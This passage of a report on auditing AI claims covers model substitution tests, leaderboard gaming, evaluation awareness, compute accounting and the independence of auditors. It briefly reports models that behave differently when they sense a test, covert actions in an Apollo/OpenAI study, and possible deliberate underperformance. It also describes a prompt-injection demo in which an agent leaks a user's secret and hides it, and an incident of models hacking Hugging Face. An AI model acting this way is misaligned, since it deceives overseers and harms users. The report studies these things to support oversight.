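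Fresh votes are a good remedy for lucky scores, but readers still don't learn how many versions a company tried. They also don't help if a company tunes a special version to please voters. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was such a version.

Arena's scoring choices can also move models up or down. On October 12, 2026, Arena changed how it scores agents' use of the command line, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. An AI judge replaced simple rules for spotting failures, and sessions without any failures began to count in a model's favour. Many models' positions shifted. Arena published its reasons and promised recalculated scores, so outsiders can at least see that the shifts came from the new scoring method rather than from changes in the models.

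### AILuminate's division of labour

The industry consortium MLCommons keeps developers away from both the final questions and the marking in its AILuminate benchmark, which tests whether a chatbot gives harmful answers in 12 categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes one set of prompts that developers can practice with and another that they cannot see before the official test. A group of specially trained AI models marks the answers, and people rate a small share of them to check the marking.

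The final grade depends on how the chatbot compares with a reference, which combines the two best performers among small models that anyone can download. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives the scale for version 1.0:

| Grade | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference |
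| Very Good | Less than half the reference |
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of all answers |

If the reference gives harmful answers to 2% of prompts, a chatbot that does so for 0.9% is graded Very Good. If better small models later bring the reference down to 1%, the same chatbot, unchanged, is graded only Good. A buyer therefore needs to know which version of the benchmark a grade comes from.

Marking errors matter most when harmful answers are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are harmful, and the judge catches them all but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will count 199 harmful answers, almost twice the true number. The reference's score contains similar errors, so comparing the two scores cancels some of the effect. MLCommons lists errors by the judging models among the benchmark's substantial uncertainties.

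The hidden prompts are hardest to protect during the test. MLCommons tested GPT-4o and several other models through online interfaces, so the prompts left its control. Contributors to AILuminate included employees of Google and Meta, which make models of the kind it tests. Their expertise is valuable, but a neutral keeper has to make sure that nobody with access to the hidden prompts also trains a model that will be tested on them.

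### What would settle the disputes

An experiment could show how much a developer gains from holding the questions. A neutral body would write a large set of questions, give the developer a random half with solutions, and keep the rest. It would then compare the developer's next models on the two halves. It would need about 1,600 questions in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point advantage, or about 400 for a 10-point advantage. FrontierMath has 338 problems, too few for either. Elaborate secrecy would be hard to justify for ordinary tests if several developers gained nothing, but if they gained several points, a score on questions the developer already held would deserve little weight. For operating records, the decisive evidence is whether customers' documents match the company's log.

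Disputes over computation are easier to investigate. The developer and the auditor could test the same version of a model on the same questions, first with their own settings and then with each other's. If their scores matched whenever they used the same settings, they would only need to settle which settings suit the claim. If the scores still differed by more than chance would explain, one side would have made a mistake or tested a different model.

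Arena already has much of the data needed to measure the effect of selective reporting. It could publish each private version's score and, for the versions that companies later released, the score from fresh votes alone. The average drop from the private score to the fresh-vote score would show how much companies gain from picking a lucky result.

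## Whether the deployed system is the one that was checked

An auditor may have correctly measured the insurer's approval gap as 4 points in February, but that result may not describe how the insurer treats its customers in the summer. This can happen in four ways, and comparing the model's hash with the one in the audit report would reveal only some of them.

| What goes wrong | Example at the insurer | Does the model's hash change? |
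|---|---|---|
| Another model answers | A cheaper model decides some of the claims | Yes, for those claims |
| The same model runs under other settings | An engineer updates the software that runs the model | No |
| The model recognises tests | It treats invented claims more evenly than real ones | No |
| The company departs from its policy | Staff install a new version without the promised bias test | Yes, but the hash does not show whether anyone ran the test |

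### Another model in place of the declared one

A company can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model. A single reply rarely gives this away, because both models write sensible text. Let P be the declared model's distribution of possible replies to a prompt, Q the cheaper model's, and ρ the share of requests the cheaper model answers. Customers then receive replies drawn from

(1 − ρ) × P + ρ × Q

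The auditor has to judge from a limited number of replies whether ρ is zero. A test's false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags an honest service, and its power is the probability that it flags a dishonest one.

Simple checks are unreliable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* tried asking models who they were and found that a hidden instruction to answer "LLaMA" often defeated the check. Text classifiers did no better than guessing at telling four models from their compressed versions. Comparing replies word for word raises false alarms, because even with randomness turned off, the replies from commercial services never exactly matched those from a local copy of the same model.

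Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole collections of replies instead. The auditor puts the same prompts several times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model. For each pair of replies to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which the two texts agree. It then calculates

distance = (average agreement within the copy's replies) + (average agreement within the service's replies) − 2 × (average agreement between the two)

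If an endpoint runs the same model as the published weights, the distance between their two sets of replies should be close to zero. A program can estimate how large that distance could get by chance by shuffling the replies between the two sets many times and recalculating it. With about ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect compressed and watermarked versions of five models. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints offering Meta's Llama models, at less than $1 each, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. A fault in the serving software can also change the replies, so a difference does not prove fraud.

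The test is much weaker when a company uses a substitute model for only some of the replies. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, a service that used a compressed model for one request in five was no more likely to fail the test than one that always used the advertised model. Asking the same question ten times is also conspicuous, and a company that noticed could send those requests to the advertised model.

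### The rank-based test

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, ask the service each question only once and take their questions from ordinary conversations. The test works like this:

1. The auditor sends the service a prompt and gets one reply.
2. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the model 100 times on the same prompt.
3. A program scores every reply by how far down the model's own list of likely next words each chosen word stood.
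4. It records where the service's reply falls among the 100 local ones.
5. The auditor repeats this for 100 prompts.

The position of each reply is

r = (local replies with a lower score + U × local replies with the same score) ÷ 100

where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the service runs the declared model, its reply is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so the positions should spread evenly from 0 to 1. A substitute's replies tend to bunch. To measure the bunching, the program sorts the n positions and compares each with the value it would have if they were perfectly spaced:

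ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over all substitution rates from 0 to 100%. The average was 86% to 90% when the service had secretly added instructions that disabled the model's safeguards, and 39% to 64% when the substitute was the same model compressed to four bits per weight. For eight-bit versions it was only 5% to 13%, compared with the 5% that false alarms alone would produce.

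They also tried the rank-based test on live services, where it flagged a Llama model at two providers. For a Mistral model on a third service, Gao and colleagues' test flagged the model in every trial, while the rank-based test seldom did. The cause was a missing space at the start of each reply. After the researchers restored the space, the rate at which Gao and colleagues' test flagged the model fell to 21%.

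### Why 200 questions may not be enough

Suppose a company substitutes 5% of its replies, an auditor can recognise 30% of the substituted ones, and the real model never produces a reply that looks wrong. Each reply then has a 1.5% chance of exposing the company. The chance that 200 replies contain at least one recognisable substitute is

1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.30)^200 = 95%

But the real model sometimes writes odd replies too. If 1% of its replies look like a substitute's, an auditor who acts on a single odd reply will accuse 87% of honest services. The auditor therefore has to wait for more odd replies, which makes cheating harder to catch. In the last column below, the company uses a substitute model for 5% of replies, and 1% of the real model's replies look odd.

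| The auditor flags a service with | Honest service, 1% odd replies | Honest service, 2% odd replies | Dishonest service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more odd replies | 87% | 98% | 99% |
| More than 5 | 2% | 21% | 37% |
| More than 8 | Under 0.1% | 2% | 6% |

The auditor does not know how many odd replies to expect from a particular company. Providers choose how much randomness to allow, penalise repeated words and add their own default instructions, usually without telling anyone. These choices are legitimate, but they change the replies. If the auditor tolerates enough odd replies to pass the most unusual honest service, a dishonest service with ordinary settings can differ considerably from the system that was checked and still pass.

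### API-TAIL

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, a paper from October, try to remove most of the honest variation before counting odd replies. Their program measures how surprising each reply is to the declared model. The surprise of a word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Adding up the words of a reply gives a score:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

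Legitimate differences in settings tend to shift all the scores together, while a substitute system adds a few replies with unusually high scores. The program therefore searches for the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at which the batch's scores centre on zero, then counts the replies that still score above 3.

To set the threshold, Mei and colleagues ran the declared model under 16 to 19 combinations of plausible honest settings. For each combination, they found the number of odd-looking replies that 95% of honest audits would not exceed, and they used the highest of these numbers. The resulting threshold is between 5 and 8 replies out of 200, depending on the model and reply length, and a service fails only if it has more odd-looking replies than that. In the idealised case above, the auditor would expect three.

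The researchers tested two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, and collected 143,955 replies. The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 services they had classed as honest based on published details and a short test. An audit of 200 replies cost less than 16 cents in fees.

| Declared model | Longest reply | Substitute | Caught at 5% substitution | Caught at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
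| Qwen | 30 tokens | Previous release | 9% | 33% |
| Qwen | 400 tokens | Previous release | 19% | 69% |
| Gemma | 30 tokens | Cheaper model from the same family | 29% | 89% |
| Gemma | 400 tokens | Cheaper model from the same family | 95% | 100% |

When the researchers adjusted the two older tests to tolerate the same honest settings, neither ever detected 10% substitution in the short replies. API-TAIL also missed some substitutions. It almost never detected the previous Qwen release in long replies when that release came from its developer's own platform, even at 25% substitution.

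The test's results also depend heavily on which settings count as honest. When the researchers left out repetition penalties, the test flagged Qwen's own developer in 27% of audits with short replies. The test flagged another provider, which openly adds its own instructions to every request, in 79% to 99% of audits.

The researchers simulated dishonest services by mixing substituted replies with genuine ones, which they generated on their own computers under default settings. A real dishonest service could choose settings that hide the substitution better. Since nobody outside the 26 services knows what they were running, a low rate of alarms could partly reflect missed substitutions.

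### What auditors have found on the market

These three tests need a local copy of the declared model, so customers can't use them on models whose weights are secret, such as GPT-5. Customers can instead compare a service with the developer's official one. Lin, Wan and colleagues did this for ten companies that resell access to many developers' models (*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, 2026). They asked 24 models 55 questions on mathematics, science, recent events and geography, and trained classifiers to recognise each model from signs such as the length of its reasoning steps. Then they put the same questions to the resellers.

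The classifier recognised 97% of replies from OpenAI's official GPT-5 service. Of the nine resellers that offered GPT-5, five scored 89% or more and the other four scored between 13% and 71%. Lin and colleagues also found a reseller that charged 63% more for GPT-4o than its own published prices implied. A low score is a good reason to investigate, though unusual settings could explain part of it.

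Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to leading models in countries where the developers don't. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers, so some published findings about a named model may concern a different one. They audited eight models on each of three services, and 11 of the 24 combinations failed a fingerprint test, which identifies a model from its replies to specially written questions. In a trial where the researchers knew the correct results, honest services wrongly failed this test 3% of the time. At that rate, fewer than one of the 24 would be expected to fail by accident.

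The fingerprints are weaker evidence of which model replaced the declared one. Two services selling GPT-5 appeared to be running GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet they scored only 2 to 8 points below the official service on a hard mathematics test, which is surprisingly good for a model that small. In two other failures, the closest match was a more expensive model than the one on sale, which a company trying to save money would be unlikely to serve.

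Audits become much more reliable if the company cooperates. Under *DiFR*, the company and the auditor use the same random seed, the number that determines a model's "random" choices. This leaves the company very little freedom over the model's replies, so the auditor can check each word against a trusted copy of the model. The method distinguished four-bit versions from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, despite small numerical differences between computers.

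In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) have the company add a hidden watermark to the summary of its model's reasoning. The auditor holds the secret key and checks whether the summary favours the right words. A company could still write the summary with one model and the answer with another. Enclaves can bind the answer to an audited model, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found that they reduced a busy server's total output by less than 3%.

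### The same model under different settings

The fingerprint of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched on all three shadow APIs, but the model answered only about 37% of a set of medical questions correctly on each, compared with 84% on the official service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the sellers had turned off or limited the model's reasoning to save money. Customers may therefore have received the model they paid for, but in a much less accurate form.

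Changing the software that runs a model can change its answers, even when nobody intends it to. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five open models on six programs that companies and researchers use to serve them. They kept the weights, prompts and hardware the same, and always took the model's most likely next word. One model's score on a set of school mathematics problems still ranged from 61.9% to 78.5%. The same model's vulnerability to prompts designed to get round its safeguards varied by 8.9 points.

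These programs round numbers differently and have different default settings. A tiny difference can change one word, which then affects everything the model writes after it. Across the 20 combinations of model and test, the median difference between the best and worst program was 3.3 points, smaller than in the extreme case. A difference of that size could still push an insurer's gap from 4 points to above 5 after a routine update that leaves the weights and their hash unchanged.

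An audit report therefore needs to record the serving program, its version and its settings as well as the model. Remote attestation can cover all of these if the signed measurements include them. Pape and colleagues surveyed 35,000 research papers and found that authors rarely report which program they used.

### A model that recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it has detected that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. If one of each is picked at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the real test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

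Recognising a test changes how a model behaves. Later in 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against its instructions, for example by hiding information from its users. Covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered its reasoning to strengthen that belief, and more common when they weakened it. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests. Transluce's finding that models are slightly more cautious with apparent AI-lab staff also suggests this.

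Attestation does not help here, even when it works perfectly. The chip can correctly sign that the same weights, program and settings handled both the test and the customer's request, but the inputs differ, and the model responds to that difference. A mathematical proof has the same limitation. So do the tests for substitution, because the service is running the declared model.

Auditors can make a test harder to recognize by using material from real use. The insurer's auditors could use last month's claims, with their spelling mistakes and missing forms, instead of 400 tidy invented ones. They can also check whether decisions on customers' claims follow the same pattern as decisions in the test. Dangerous abilities are harder to check this way, because auditors can't wait for real misuse, such as a customer building a weapon. A developer could also train a model to deliberately do badly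 on such tests. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe making tests withstand this as a very difficult open problem.

### What companies promise and what they do

A company can run exactly the model it declared and still break its promises about how it builds and releases models. In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including commitments on outside testing and the protection of model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies' disclosures against a detailed guide based on those commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights.

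Those scores measure public evidence of good conduct, so a company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it would score zero, and one that publishes a good policy but ignores it might score well. The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders can't check the commitments than that companies have broken them.

Baker and colleagues mention that leading companies have sometimes fallen short of commitments to invest in safety. In 2023, for example, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Fortune reported the following year, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received it. Nobody outside the company had a way to measure how much computing power the team received.

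### Accounting for computing power

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the study by Baker and colleagues, describes how outsiders could measure such things. It is about rules for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, so it would not catch an insurer with a spare model on one server. For declared work, an inspector would make three checks:

- **The work really happened.** The inspector repeats parts of a declared training run on trusted computers and compares the results.
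- **It had the required properties.** The inspector tests the resulting model, or examines its data and code, to see whether it meets the rule.
- **It adds up.** The inspector compares all the declared work with what the data centre could have done.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which can supply 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. The company declares 12 million for training, 7 million for answering customers and 1.5 million of idle time. That leaves 1.1 million unexplained, enough to run about 500 chips on undeclared work for the whole period.

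In practice the sum is much harder. If the inspector estimates the total from the site's electricity use and is off by 5%, the missing 1.1 million chip-hours could just be measurement error. A company could also report 12 million chip-hours for a training run that efficient engineers could complete in 10 million, and secretly use the other 2 million. Inspectors would need good estimates of how much computing each job should take, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem. They would also have to look for undeclared data centres.

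The study proposes six largely independent sources of evidence, so that a cheat who defeated one would still have to face the others.

| Source of evidence | How it would work | State of development in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep protected records of their work | Some versions common, but not secure enough against states |
| Network taps | Devices inspect the data passing between chips | Analysis methods and suitable devices still needed |
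| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors estimate total work and repeat samples of it | Sensors, sealed enclosures and trusted computers still needed |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Used in other fields |
| National intelligence | States gather their own evidence | Used in other fields |

The last three need little new technology, but how well they work depends on whether the people involved talk. The technical sources could probably be evaded until researchers make substantial progress.

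Petrie and colleagues propose stronger hardware, a sealed case around each AI chip with a second processor inside that monitors all data going in and out. The device could certify, for example, that a training run stayed below a computing limit, without revealing the model. If anyone opened the case, the device would erase its secret keys, so a forger could not extract them the way researchers have extracted keys from today's enclaves. Nobody has built such a device to the standard the proposal requires, and Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to compromise on security.

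### Evidence for single actions

AI agents add another difficulty because they act without a person approving each step. An agent that passed its audit may later do something harmful, even with the same model and settings, because it has met a new situation. Some researchers therefore want to check each action when the agent tries to take it.

Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, takes the idea from professions such as medicine, where a doctor needs a verified patient record and a valid licence to prescribe a controlled drug, whatever the doctor's reasoning. If the insurer used an agent to pay claims, the method would work as follows:

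1. The agent tells a control program that it wants to pay a $3,000 claim. The program issues a unique number for this request and lists the evidence it requires.
2. The agent asks the policy register whether the customer has cover, and a repair firm whether the damage is real. Each sends back a signed answer containing the request number and an expiry time.
3. The control program checks the signatures, numbers and times, then applies a fixed rule. Without all the evidence, it refuses.
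4. If the rule allows the payment, the program makes it or gives the agent permission limited to that payment. It records the decision and the evidence in a log that reveals later changes.

The agent can't forge the evidence, because it lacks the signing keys, and it can't reuse an old answer for a new claim. But a signature shows only who made a statement, and the repair firm may be mistaken or dishonest. An agent could also break a harmful plan into steps that each pass the check. Salfeld-Nebgen has published a working demonstration but does not report tests of it in real use.

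The company also decides which actions need evidence. An insurer would naturally choose payments, since they cost it money. Refusals would then go unchecked, and the approval gap between groups could grow to 8 points even if every payment had all the required evidence.

CORDE records a different kind of action, an agent's disclosure of private information. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which runs the agent in an enclave that releases a user's data only after a second enclave has logged the exact contents, the recipient and the reason. In their demonstration, a user asked an agent for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained hidden instructions to send another website a secret the user had shared earlier. The agent followed the instructions and told the user only the opening hours, but the log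 showed what it had sent.

In a test with many requests to outside services, logging made tasks take about 0.4% longer. CORDE does not stop a leak, and the user learns of it only by reading the log. CORDE protects the log from the company running the service only as long as nobody breaks the enclaves.

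## Who chooses, pays and supervises the auditor

A chip can sign the insurer's score, and a proof can show that nobody altered it, but a human auditor still has to choose the test claims, approve the code and sign the opinion. If the insurer hires the auditor and can hire a different one next year, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Economists have measured the effect of this arrangement in audits of factory pollution in India.

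### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The state of Gujarat requires its dirtier factories to undergo an environmental audit every year. Under the usual system, a factory chose and paid an auditor, who measured the pollution in its smoke and waste water and reported the readings to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe what happened when they and the regulator changed the system for 233 factories, picked at random from 473:

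1. The factory no longer chose its auditor. The experiment assigned one at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of a price agreed with the factory.
3. A separate technical team repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements, a step known as a back-check.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

The other 240 factories kept the old system. Auditors there reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Factories audited under the new rules then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations (a fifth of the usual spread between factories), and the dirtiest cut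 theirs most.

Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. The false reports therefore weren't just the work of a few dishonest or badly trained auditors. Gujarat's auditors already needed the regulator's approval, so certification hadn't prevented the false reports. But the experiment introduced the changes together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the back-checks.

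### How much of this applies to AI

Many organisations that assess AI are small, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* warns that they can become financially dependent on the companies whose products they evaluate. An insurer that must keep a gap within 5 points, and may rehire the auditor who measures it, is in much the same position as a Gujarat factory. A regulator with enough audit reports could look for the same clustering just below the limit, such as many gaps of 4.8 or 4.9 points and hardly any of 5.1.

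Back-checks would also work on the insurer's audit. Suppose an auditor changed two of the 400 answers to get the insurer through, and a second team reran 80 of the claims, picked at random, on the same version of the model. The team would have a 36% chance of finding at least one changed answer. An auditor who did this for five clients would have an 89% chance of being caught. The calculation assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same claim, which is reasonable to require of a claims model but not of most chatbots.

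Tests of the most advanced AI models are harder to repeat and interpret than measurements of a chimney's emissions, where two teams at least agree on the units. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. A back-check could confirm that the auditor ran a test honestly even if the test was bad. In Gujarat, the regulator had also decided which pollutants mattered, whereas an AI company that sets the scope of its own audit can get a favourable report without anyone writing anything false.

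Auditors can depend on developers for access as well as money. METR says it takes no funding from the leading AI companies (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*), but it needs their permission to examine unreleased models. Paying METR from a central fund would not change that. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, seems less dependent on developers. In a discussion attached to *Notes on axes of variation in third-party risk assessment*, one of its staff writes that losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer" but would not threaten the organisation's existence.

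The experiment is good evidence that independent assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together make auditors report more truthfully on something they know how to measure. It provides little evidence about how large the effect would be for AI, or whether it would persist if only four or five organisations were qualified to do the audits.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City has required outside audits of some AI systems since July 2023, when it began enforcing Local Law 144. Employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias each year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tools.

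The auditor works out an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = (group's selection rate) ÷ (selection rate of the most-selected group)

If a tool selected 82% of one group and 74% of another, the second group's impact ratio would be 0.90. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool, although the employer might face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

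The employer decides whether the law applies to it. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer that says its recruiters give the score and the interview equal weight needs no audit, and outsiders can't see how the recruiters actually decide.

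Employers and the vendors of their tools also supply the data. If an employer has too little of its own, the auditor can use records from other employers or invented test data. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The rules bar auditors who helped build or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but the employer can still choose and pay its auditor.

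Few employers have published audits. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 373 employers without a report may have broken the law, used no such tool, or decided that the law did not cover theirs. The researchers called this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell these cases apart. This also makes it easy for an employer that dislikes its result to withhold it and conclude that it never needed an audit.

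In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement. The department responsible had relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools did not reach the right department. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

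The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) suggests that the scope of New York's law was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Weak enforcement and employers' discretion probably also mattered. The law formally required auditors to be independent, but New York had no equivalent of Gujarat's back-checks, and most employers never published an audit.

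### Five ways to supervise auditors

Most proposals for AI change at least one of the arrangements that the Gujarat experiment changed.

| Remedy | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who checks the auditor's work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An auditor of auditors | The company | The company | A supervisory board, by inspecting samples |
| Licensed verifiers | The company, from an approved list | Usually the company | The licensing agency, if it has the power |
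| A clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Industry, through the clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, if it adds back-checks |
| Government testing | The government | Taxpayers | Courts and legislators, if they can see the results |
| Liability insurance | The liability insurer | The company, through its premium | The liability insurer, when it has to pay out |

The United States responded to accounting scandals by creating **an auditor of auditors**. Arthur Andersen, which had signed the energy company Enron's accounts, collapsed after Enron's fraud came to light. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites the case to show that one fraud can destroy an auditor, which gives auditors a strong reason to be careful, though that reason was not strong enough for Arthur Andersen. In 2002, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight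 Board, which registers the firms that audit listed companies, inspects samples of their work and can fine or ban them. Listed companies still choose and pay their auditors, through a committee of independent directors.

An inspector of AI auditors could take the file on the insurer's audit, pick claims from the call-centre log and check whether the auditor should have noticed the 600 missing refusals. But the inspection would come after people had relied on the audit, and it would not end poor work. In its 2023 inspections, the accounting board found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it examined. It picks many audits because they look risky, so the share among all audits is probably lower.

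Accountants also had detailed standards long before they had this inspector. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. An inspector can't easily discipline an AI auditor without written standards to judge the work against.

**Licensed verifiers**, often called independent verification organisations, are private bodies that a government approves to audit AI companies. Licensing can keep out auditors who lack the skills or own shares in the company they audit, but it doesn't stop licensed firms from competing to be the most lenient, as Gujarat's approved auditors apparently did. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. For example, a licensed firm's certificate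 for a narrow test might help the insurer defend itself in court without protecting claimants.

### A clearinghouse for assigning auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes the scheme closest to the Gujarat rules. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and assign auditors to audits as a neutral intermediary. The insurer would pay its fee without knowing who would examine its model, and the auditor would not need the insurer's goodwill to get its next job.

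The memo says that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by AI companies or vendors they select. This is nearly true of unreleased models, but outsiders also test public chatbots.

Because the fees are voluntary, the companies with most to hide could stay out. A company that joined could also leave after an unfavourable audit, so the clearinghouse might hesitate to upset its largest contributors. Congress could solve this by making the fee compulsory, or government customers could refuse to buy from companies outside the scheme.

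Assigning auditors would be difficult because a biosecurity specialist can't replace an expert in computer hacking, and a developer will want some say over who sees its model weights. The clearinghouse could let a company object to an auditor on stated security grounds, but it would have to limit the objections to keep the company from choosing its own auditor again. The memo also does not include back-checks among its four main recommendations. Without them, an assigned auditor could be independent of the company and still do careless work.

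### Government testers and liability insurers

A government could run the tests itself. The company then couldn't choose a more lenient evaluator, and officials could use classified knowledge, for example about weapons, that private evaluators lack. An executive order from June 2, 2026, asks AI companies to give the US government access to advanced models a month before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

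The public has little way to judge such tests. In September, a coalition urged President Trump, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), to release the framework officials use to review the models. The signatories objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access. Officials have good reason to keep dangerous test material secret, but that does not justify keeping the rules of the process secret.

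In its comments on one proposed framework for federal oversight, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised a different objection, that experts have no agreed way to measure the loss of control over a model, or even its ability to help with cyber or biological attacks. Under the proposal, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would develop the methods later, together with the companies whose models it would measure. The companies would contribute inside knowledge, but they would also be helping to design the tests of their own models.

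Political pressure is another risk. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies' independence and expertise, and partly for that reason it prefers private auditors under federal supervision. Its proposed clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so the plan would reduce the risk but not remove it.

Liability insurers pay when a customer's product harms someone, so they can lose money if they certify a dangerous system as safe. AIUC, the company behind AIUC-1, already both certifies and insures AI systems. But it earns money by selling policies, so its incentive to be strict has to outweigh its incentive to approve systems.

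Checks by a liability insurer work best for harms that are frequent and lead to lawsuits, such as wrong payments made by an AI agent. The insurer would have less reason to look for an 8-point gap in approval rates if few of the people refused found out about it. Its checks would also give too little weight to the worst disasters, because with a policy limit of $100 million it would pay the same for a $100 million loss as for a $10 billion one.

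### Evaluators' ties to the companies

The best-qualified evaluators often know the people they are evaluating. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading companies. Critics have also singled out individuals at METR for ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with many members who worry about dangers from advanced AI.

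The dispute turned to personal ties after METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. Companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at the leading labs are well suited to testing their models.

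None of this shows that METR softened a finding, but it does mean that readers can't tell from a funding statement alone whether an evaluator is independent. Fuller disclosure, including of family ties, would help. So would a second evaluator with different contacts, though one may be hard to find. Booz Allen, a defence contractor that evaluates AI for clients, has different contacts, but its head of AI told Curi that many existing evaluations measure performance and neglect matters such as how much a model's answers vary. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese labs review one another's models. Rivals would have no reason to be lenient, but they would have an incentive to exaggerate faults and copy methods.

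### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). The accord calls for four layers of control: safeguards on the models, an internal team that checks the safeguards, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

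Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes the accord's third layer, under which a company will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls work as intended. The company chooses the auditor, whose reports go to the board committee. None of the four layers requires anyone to publish these reports or specifies what the auditor may see.

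Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could therefore keep its promise by buying a certificate for a single agent, while another could keep the same promise by giving several evaluators employee-like access for months.

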